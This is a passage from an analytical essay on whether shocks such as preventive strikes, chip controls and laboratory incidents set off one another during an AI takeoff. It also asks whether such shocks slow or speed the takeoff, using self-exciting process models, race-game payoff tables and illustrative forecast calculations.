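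Dividing the estimates for the American and British markets by the decay rate gives branching ratios, the average number of jumps that one jump directly sets off. An American jump set off about 0.84 American jumps and 0.65 British ones. A British jump set off about 0.35 British jumps and 0.06 American ones, though the last figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The triggered jumps came about 18 days later on average. On these estimates, the American market had 4.6 jumps a year, of which only 0.4 were background jumps, not set off by earlier ones.

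Aït-Sahalia and colleagues also read press reports about 63 days when American shares fell by more than 3 percent, to find out where each episode started and whether it spread. The reports support the model's finding that trouble usually spread outwards from America. But the model assumes a constant background rate of jumps over 29 years, so it probably attributes to contagion some jumps caused by long periods of bad economic news. It also can't identify whether a fall spreads through trade, lending or fear.

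Studies of violence find self-excitation too. *Nonlinear Hawkes Processes* (2013) describes models of retaliation between pairs of street gangs, as well as Porter and White's study of daily terrorist attacks in Indonesia from 1994 to 2007. *Flexible multivariate spatio-temporal Hawkes process models of terrorism* (2022) mentions similar work on bombings in Northern Ireland. The strength of the effect varies by place. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019), civilian deaths in Syria were highly clustered, while those in England mostly fitted a steady background rate.

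These results make retaliation between states plausible, but they can't be used to estimate a branching ratio for attacks on AI programmes. A gang can shoot at a rival many times a year with few consequences, whereas a government that bombs a data centre risks a war.

No published study appears to fit a self-exciting process to export controls or AI incidents. The closest work, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), is theoretical. It models many AI agents that run on the same underlying model and can spread failures to one another. Dividing the agents into separate groups limits the spread but doesn't protect them from a flaw in the model they share. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, use illustrative numbers and leave it to others to estimate them from data.

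### Contagion or a common cause

Rising AI capability can also make shocks cluster without any of them causing another, as in the Cox process described earlier. Hawkes showed in 1971 that a Cox process can have the same average rate and covariance (how strongly events bunch together at each interval) as a self-exciting process, so no test based only on those quantities can tell the two processes apart. Tests that use more of the record sometimes can, but they need many events.

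An analyst who overlooks a rise in the background rate can greatly overestimate contagion. Suppose the background rate is 0.1 shocks a month for a year and then, because AI has improved, 0.5 a month for the next, with no contagion. On average, 7.2 shocks will occur over the two years. If the analyst assumes that the first year's rate continued, they would expect only 2.4 outside shocks. To explain three times as many, they would set 1/(1 − n) to 3 and conclude that n was 0.67, when it was really zero.

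Boumezoued and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated cyberattacks. The true branching ratio was 0.71, and newly published software weaknesses triggered many of the attacks. A model that left out the weaknesses estimated the ratio at 1.04, which would mean that cascades grow without limit. A model that included them estimated 0.69. With real attack records, a better choice of data on software weaknesses nearly halved the estimated contagion.

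Researchers studying markets and earthquakes have made the same mistake. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) recounts how models with a constant background rate gave estimates of n close to 1 in both fields, and how models with more flexible background rates overturned that result. For example, *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) estimated n at only 0.41 for trading in Japanese share futures.

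If the background rate is flexible enough to follow every bump in the data, real contagion will be counted as background. Sornette tests whether a temporary rise in n or a temporary rise in the background rate fits the data better. In his simulations, this method misclassified an outside surge as contagion less than 1 percent of the time. It works less well if the analyst is wrong about how long each event's influence lasts, and nobody knows how long that is for AI shocks.

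If n really is 0.67, preventing one outside shock prevents three shocks on average, and a quick truce after the first is very valuable. But if rising capability causes all the shocks, preventing one doesn't change the chance of the others.

### What data would separate them

The best evidence that one shock led to another is a record of what provoked each one. Epidemiologists get such records by tracing contacts. In South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, Sornette's method showed that the spread through hospitals had collapsed by 28 May, before new cases peaked, and contact tracing gave the same result. For AI shocks, the equivalent would be official orders, minutes or stated reasons.

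Trade measures come closest to having such a record. Of the eleven tightening measures listed earlier, four responded to another measure on the list, which suggests an n of about 0.36. But all four were Chinese responses to American measures, an average of 0.67 per American measure. Because no Chinese measure set off another, a cascade at these rates would stop after one step. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 even led to a truce. Eleven measures are far too few to be conclusive, and stated reasons can be false, but the list shows why it helps to know which country was responding to which.

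Analysts can also measure the common cause separately. Hawkes pointed out that if they can observe this outside driver, they can check whether events follow it or one another. For AI, they would need dated measures of spending, construction and capability, including capability inside the laboratories. If shocks kept following one another while AI progress had paused, that would be evidence of contagion, provided people weren't still reacting to the earlier progress.

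Accidents would provide an even better test. If trade restrictions rose just after an earthquake closed a chip plant, AI progress could not be the cause of both. Local politics offers far more cases. American towns and counties all face the same AI models, but they have adopted hundreds of data-centre moratoria at different times. Researchers could compare places near a new moratorium with similar places farther away. Most moratoria are too minor to count as shocks, and towns may copy one another more readily than states do, but there are enough moratoria for a statistical estimate.

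The available counts of AI incidents are poorly suited to testing whether one shock makes the next more likely. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that public databases miss many harms and sometimes combine several related events in one entry. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which assembled 1,901 incidents, treats later investigations, lawsuits and recalls as part of the original incident. This is sensible for counting harms, but it removes the reactions that a study of contagion would need. Its method also keeps records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same incident, so duplicates could be mistaken for new incidents triggered by the first.

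The timing of reports can make it look as if one incident caused another when it did not. Anthropic searched for its own break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A model fitted to disclosure dates would count OpenAI's incident as a cause of Anthropic's, although it only prompted the search. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes correcting for such problems by combining incident reports with measures of how much people use a system, estimates of reporting delay, and Google search data on public attention. The same information could help separate contagion from wider use or closer scrutiny.

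### What a few events can tell us

In the four years to late 2026, no state openly carried out a preventive strike on a rival's AI programme. If strikes occur at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4λ), which falls below 5 percent when λ exceeds about 0.75. Four years without an open strike therefore rule out higher rates at 95 percent confidence.

This bound is very weak. At 0.75 strikes a year, the chance of at least one next year would be 53 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 a year would take 30 years without a strike. The calculation also assumes that the hazard stays the same. If the hazard during a takeoff is ten times what it was in those four years, the bound becomes 7.5 a year, which is too high to be useful. The record is even less informative about covert sabotage. If the public learned of only half the attacks, the bound would double to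 1.5 a year.

A forecaster can combine such a record with earlier beliefs. The usual method, called gamma-Poisson updating, describes those beliefs with two numbers, a and b. Roughly, the forecaster's opinion counts for as much as having watched for b years and seen a strikes. After watching for longer:

expected rate = (a + strikes observed) / (b + years observed)

The table applies this to two invented forecasters:

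| | Doubtful forecaster | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | a = 0.5, b = 10 | a = 1, b = 2 |
| Expected strikes a year at the start | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| After four quiet years | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| If a strike follows in the fifth year | 0.10 | 0.29 |

After four years without a strike, the doubtful forecaster puts the chance of one in the next two years at 6 percent, and the worried forecaster puts it at 25 percent. Their estimated strike rates started ten times apart and are still nearly five times apart. A strike tomorrow would triple the doubtful forecaster's estimated rate, so both should expect to revise their estimates substantially if one happens.

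Nobody can estimate the branching ratio, n, of preventive strikes from this record, because there has been no first strike for others to follow. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues similarly note that a period without market jumps provides no information about how jumps spread, and a period with only a few provides little. Sornette finds that the ability to detect an n above 1 depends on n − 1 times the square root of the number of events that could have set off others. Even if investigators knew what had provoked every shock, they would need roughly 70 to 80 shocks for a 50% chance of showing that an n of 1.2 was above 1.

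### Experts and simulations

Expert judgement can supply the starting beliefs. Specialists know things that a count of strikes leaves out, such as how long a military operation takes to prepare or what a government said in private talks. Delaney's estimate for mutual assured AI malfunction is useful partly because he gives the separate steps, so a critic can change one of them.

But an expert asked in late 2026 already knows that four years have passed without a strike, so updating their answer on those years would count them twice. Experts also read the same reports and talk to one another. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten experts is about as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent ones, and adding more experts can't raise that figure above two. It is also impossible to check whether these experts' probabilities have been accurate, because the events they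 are forecasting haven't happened before.

Unlike history, a simulation can be rerun to test whether one shock makes another more likely. The organisers of a tabletop exercise could run the same AI takeoff many times and start a randomly chosen half of the games with a market crash. If players then imposed more trade restrictions in those games, the crash would be the cause, because AI capability would be the same in both groups. This could reveal a chain that nobody had thought of, or show that players usually respond to a first shock by negotiating. However, the results would only show how people behave in an exercise, where they risk nothing by escalating and may find restraint boring.

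A computer can simulate a takeoff a million times, but the programmer has to choose how strongly each shock affects the next. If the programmer sets n to 0.8, each outside shock will lead to an average of five shocks in total, but that result isn't evidence that n is actually 0.8. Simulations are still useful for finding out which assumptions matter. In the earlier table, raising n from 0 to 0.8 adds only 0.12 expected shocks to a six-month takeoff but 0.77 to an 18-month one, so a forecaster who expects a very short takeoff needs to know much less about contagion.

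## Whether these shocks slow a fast takeoff or speed it up

An 18-month takeoff that suffers three shocks could stretch to two years or more. It could also take less than 18 months, if governments respond to each shock by putting more money and chips into AI than the shock took away. A shock *damps* takeoff if, counting all the reactions to it, progress is slower than it would have been without the shock, and *amplifies* takeoff if progress is faster.

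### A feedback model

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Let v₀ be the speed of AI progress without shocks and v the actual speed, on a new scale where speed 1 completes a takeoff in 24 months and speed 4 completes it in six. Shocks arrive at a rate of kv a month, in proportion to speed. Each shock sets progress back by D months and prompts a response that adds R months of progress, such as state funding, a domestic chip industry or looser rules.

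In an average month, shocks therefore cost kv(D − R) months of progress, and the actual speed is:

v = v₀ × [1 − kv(D − R)]

The actual speed appears on both sides because faster progress provokes more shocks, which then change the speed. Solving for v gives:

v = v₀ / (1 + v₀k(D − R))

With k = 0.05, D = 3 and R = 1, each shock delays progress by a net two months, and speeds of 1 and 4 fall to 0.91 and 2.86. If R is 5 instead, each shock advances progress by a net two months, and the speeds rise to 1.11 and 6.67.

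Both effects are larger in a faster takeoff because more progress happens in each month. The 24-month and six-month takeoffs each have 1.2 shocks on average. With R = 1, the shocks add 2.4 months to each takeoff, which lengthens the 24-month one by 10% and the six-month one by 40%. With R = 5, the shocks shorten each takeoff by 2.4 months, so the six-month one lasts 3.6 months.

The choice of hazard matters much more for the fast takeoff than for the slow one:

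| Shocks per month | Speed 1, R = 1 | Speed 4, R = 1 | Speed 1, R = 5 | Speed 4, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 1.10 | 4.40 |
| 0.05v | 0.91 | 2.86 | 1.11 | 6.67 |
| 0.05v² | 0.92 | 2.15 | 1.13 | No solution |

The last entry has no solution because each response provokes more shocks, which bring larger responses, without limit. With the middle hazard, the same thing happens once v₀ reaches 10. In reality, governments would run out of money and chips. The model is already implausible at a speed of 6.67, where a shock arrives every three months and research loses three months of work to each one, so ordinary research never happens and all the progress comes from responses.

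### Late responses and permanent ones

In the model, damage and response happen at the same time. In practice, a blockade stops chip deliveries at once, while a domestic chip plant built in response opens years later. Even a response that takes only a year would arrive after a six-month takeoff had ended. The same shock could therefore speed up a five-year takeoff but slow a six-month one.

A new chip plant also keeps producing, so its value depends on how much of the takeoff remains. Suppose a shock delays the takeoff by three months and the response permanently raises its speed by 10 percent. With 60 months of work left, the response saves about five and a half months, so the shock speeds up the takeoff overall. With six months left, the response saves only about two weeks, so the shock slows it. The delay and the savings are equal when 33 months of work are left.

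A delayed reaction can also make progress stop and restart. Suppose people react to the previous period's speed, with R = 1. If v₀ is 4, speed goes from 4 to 2.4 to 3.04 and settles near 2.86. If v₀ is 12, the first period provokes so many shocks that progress stops in the second. Nothing alarming happens during the stop, so opposition fades and speed returns to 12 in the third period. The average speed is about the same as without the delay, but the speed in any single period would be a very misleading measure of the takeoff.

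### Compute that piles up during a pause

A ban on training may leave companies free to keep buying chips. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so a laboratory that pauses for a year can resume at twice its old speed. If an 18-month takeoff pauses for δ months starting in month z, it ends in month T, where:

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(δ/12) − 1)

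A one-year pause at the start of the takeoff delays its end by only 5.2 months. The same pause in month 12 delays it by 9.3 months, because less time remains in the takeoff to use the extra chips.

A one-year pause at the start also shortens the time AI takes to cross the second half of the capability range, from 2.9 months to 2.1. If people react to the square of AI's speed, as in the earlier hazard of 6.48v², the chance of a shock while AI is advancing rises from 48 to 61 percent.

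A laboratory doesn't have to use all the compute it has accumulated. Gan calculates that, after a year, an eighth of it would be enough to follow the original path, compared with half before. A government that limited laboratories to that share would get the full twelve months of delay, but it would have to enforce the limit while unused chips sat in the same buildings.

The shrinking response window, the time left to answer cheating, also limits how long a pause between rival countries can last. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, deterring a secret advance costs more than cooperation is worth to either country. If the agreement collapsed then, research could restart at about three times its old speed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months. These dates depend on invented national payoffs, so the direction of the result is more useful than the numbers.

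Compute accumulates after only some kinds of shock. Bombing a data centre destroys compute that could have been used later, and a blockade stops the supply of new chips.

### Takeoffs that end, or escape

Some shocks would end the takeoff permanently, for example by destroying the industries it depends on. If each shock has a one in ten chance of doing this and there are 1.2 shocks per takeoff on average, 11 percent of takeoffs never finish. This percentage is the same whether the other shocks slow the takeoff or speed it up, and it can't be seen in an average takeoff speed.

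With an average of 1.2 shocks per takeoff, 30 percent of takeoffs have none and run at v₀. A long response delay would leave more of the fastest takeoffs unaffected by shocks.

### The case that fast takeoffs limit themselves

People can destroy or forbid things faster than they can build them. The quickest large response to a shock would probably be to move computing power from customers to researchers. In Gan's scenario, laboratories put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety. Moving the customers' whole share to research on the first day would shorten the takeoff from 18 months to 14.6. Moving it in month nine would save two months, and moving it in month 15 would save less than one. A late shock that delayed the takeoff by three months would therefore be hard to make up for, even for a government willing to cut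 off every customer.

A shock to the leading country could also slow its rivals, because they learn from it. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. The follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, so an attack that permanently stopped the leader would drastically slow progress at the frontier.

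The 81 percent is the weak point, because nobody has measured it. Gan infers it from a six-month lead and the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take about a year. A follower that was six months behind, had as much compute as the leader and did all its own research would catch up in 4.4 months and then continue at full speed. If the Chinese programme is closer to this, bombing American data centres would mostly change who is ahead.

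Competition also limits the damage from a shock that hits only one company. In Gan's model of three laboratories, if one cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute and finish in about 20 months instead of 18. A shock has to hit all the leading laboratories, or something they share, such as TSMC, to slow the frontier by much.

### The case that shocks drive the race on

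*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a security dilemma, in which a country's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. Because AI capability is hard to observe, each side may believe the other is pulling ahead, and the natural response is to spend more and regulate less. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race.

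Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, R could be large, because an American crash programme might prompt a Chinese one that would not otherwise have existed.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when fear of catastrophe restrains both sides. In this RAND model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than a half.

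With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, each country's payoff is:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 4 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If the danger, c, is less than 2, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 2, a country prefers to hold back when its rival does. The general threshold for c is (0.5 − x)(A − B). A frightening accident that raised both governments' estimates of c could therefore slow the race.

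However, c makes no difference in the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates. The country suffers the catastrophe either way, so accelerating leaves it 2 better off than holding back, whether c is 1 or 1,000.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory on this cancellation. Tan assumes the race has already begun, so each side expects the other to keep accelerating. In what Tan calls the "suicide region", both sides then deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss. In the table, if c is 20, both accelerate and get −14, because a side that held back alone would get −16. Tan finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, and concludes that smaller disasters will fail as warnings because the winner still takes everything.

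The two models therefore differ mainly over what each government expects the other to do. Abraham and colleagues think restraint also needs verification, because a government that can't see its rival holding back will assume that it isn't. Tan's conclusion also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. If, as Fearon argues, a nuclear-armed loser could keep most of what it has, A and B would be closer together and governments would have less reason to race. The laboratories' pauses in 2026 show that incidents can stop work even when a rival continues. But those pauses delayed work by weeks, when nobody was about to win, so they are a weak test of Tan's theory.

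A repeated version of the RAND model makes speed itself a problem. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in the current round, and G what a country gains in the meantime from mutual restraint compared with accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when:

G > [(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

With the same values and c = 1, G has to exceed 0.11 when p is 0.9, and 1 when p is 0.5. Anything that brings AGI closer makes restraint harder to sustain, so some damping shocks could reinforce themselves by delaying AGI and making restraint easier.

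Gan's results suggest that the value of arriving first matters more than any single delay. In Gan's model, three laboratories racing for a commercial prize finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If a head start mattered half as much for winning the prize, the race would take 29.4 months, and if it mattered twice as much, 14.6. A war scare that convinced governments that only first place counts could therefore speed AI up by more than its disruption slowed it down. Gan set how much a head start matters so that the model would reproduce the 18-month race, so the model doesn't test whether competition explains today's pace.

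### Whether a slower takeoff is a safer one

In Gan's scenarios, a change that speeds up or slows down a takeoff can make it either more or less dangerous. The figures below are the chances of catastrophe from AI before and after each change. The top row comes from Gan's model of two countries and the bottom row from the model of three laboratories.

| | Danger falls | Danger rises |
|---|---|---|
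| **AI slows down** | Both countries pause for a year: 80% to 27% | The leader caps its own monthly risk while its rival races: 80% to 97% |
| **AI speeds up** | Every laboratory has to put 25% of its compute into safety: 75% to 54% | A fourth laboratory joins the race: 75% to 81% |

The cap backfires because it slows the leader near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful rival catch up. The safety rule speeds AI up because safer laboratories can risk racing harder. They raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which shortens the takeoff to about 16 months, but they are still safer than before.

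A pause helps mainly through what people do during it. In Gan's single-laboratory model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the laboratory moves its research compute to safety during the pause and then resumes development at the original pace. If safety research achieves nothing, the same pause lowers the chance by less than five percentage points, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it. Even that small benefit assumes that advances are no more dangerous when they come faster. If they are, the faster progress after the pause could leave everyone worse off than no pause would.

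The benefit of a longer mutual pause also depends on what happens after one country finishes. With a two-year pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, and 79 percent if the other country continues its own unsafe programme.

None of these figures includes the harm done by the shock itself. Suppose a war cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent but carried a 5 percent chance of an equally bad nuclear exchange. The total risk would rise to nearly 13 percent, not counting deaths from conventional fighting. Rendall and colleagues similarly treat defeat by a rival, war and loss of control over AI as separate risks of racing.

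Reducing the danger does not require slowing AI down. Frelinger and Mueller say that their plan for a more resilient AI industry would not restrict the pace of progress. In the feedback model, resilience would lower D, so the takeoff would be faster.

### Which way each shock probably pushes

The signs below are judgements about the most advanced AI in the world, and several could be wrong.

| Shock | Takeoff of 18 months or less | Takeoff of five years or more |
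|---|---|---|
| War that closes Taiwan's chip factories | Damps, if early | Damps strongly, may end it |
| Sabotage of the leading project | Damps | Uncertain |
| American chip controls | Damps slightly, if at all | Could amplify |
| Chinese mineral controls | Almost no effect | Damps slightly |
| Credit crisis | Damps slightly | Damps |
| Bans on new data centres | Almost no effect | Damps slightly |
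| Serious incident at a laboratory | Damps slightly | Close to neutral |
| Crash programme to catch a rival | Amplifies | Amplifies |

The effect of losing Taiwan depends heavily on timing. If the supply of new chips stopped on the first day of Gan's takeoff and existing chips kept running, the takeoff would last about 32 months instead of 18. If the supply stopped in month 12, the takeoff would last only five weeks longer. These figures leave out war damage to data centres and power supplies, and any diversion of chips to the armed forces.

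Sabotage has an uncertain effect on a long takeoff because the victim has time to rebuild and to persuade its government to pay for better-protected sites. The victim may also retaliate, setting back both programmes. Chip controls could speed up a long takeoff if they led to a second advanced chip industry without greatly shrinking the first, but the controls on chipmaking tools make this far from certain.

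In a credit crisis, a government could step in as lender, especially if it feared losing to a rival. The state would then own part of the industry and have a stronger reason to protect it from regulation, which might turn the crisis into an amplifying shock.

Laboratory incidents have little net effect on the speed of a takeoff over five years, because developers can make up a few lost weeks and the repairs may prevent longer stops later. An incident bad enough to produce an international ban would slow takeoff much more.

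### What this does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without shocks, a takeoff is equally likely to last 6, 12, 24, 48 or 96 months. Shocks occur at the hazard rate given earlier, 6.48v², where v is the share of the takeoff completed per month, and each shock delays the takeoff by a net six months.

| Takeoff lasts | Without shocks | With shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 20% | 7% |
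| 12 months or less | 40% | 26% |
| 24 months or less | 60% | 54% |
| Median | 24 months | 24 months |

These shocks cut the chance of a six-month takeoff by two thirds but do not change the median. Most shocks occur in the fastest takeoffs, and many of those remain in the faster half of the forecast even after a six-month delay. In a smoother forecast, the median would move by perhaps two months.

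If each shock instead caused a two-year delay, the fast tail would split. A six-month takeoff would have a 34 percent chance of finishing in six months and a 66 percent chance of taking at least 30. Its average length would be about 32 months, which describes neither outcome well. Governments would need one plan for an uninterrupted takeoff and another for a long, interrupted one in which rivals may already be attacking each other.

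Amplifying shocks would mostly shorten slow takeoffs, because a long takeoff gives new factories and state programmes time to have an effect. A forecast that includes both amplifying and slowing shocks could therefore be narrower than one without shocks, with less probability on takeoffs shorter than one year or longer than eight.

Shocks leave the median takeoff time roughly unchanged only if that median is fairly long. According to Gan, the AI Futures forecasters' medians for the time from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI run from 9 to 18 months, while their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. With the hazard and six-month delay in the table, shocks would add an average of about four months to a nine-month takeoff and two months to an 18-month one. These forecasters would therefore have to change their medians as well as their fast tails. They would also need to give a separate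 probability that the takeoff never finishes, because added months can't represent that outcome.
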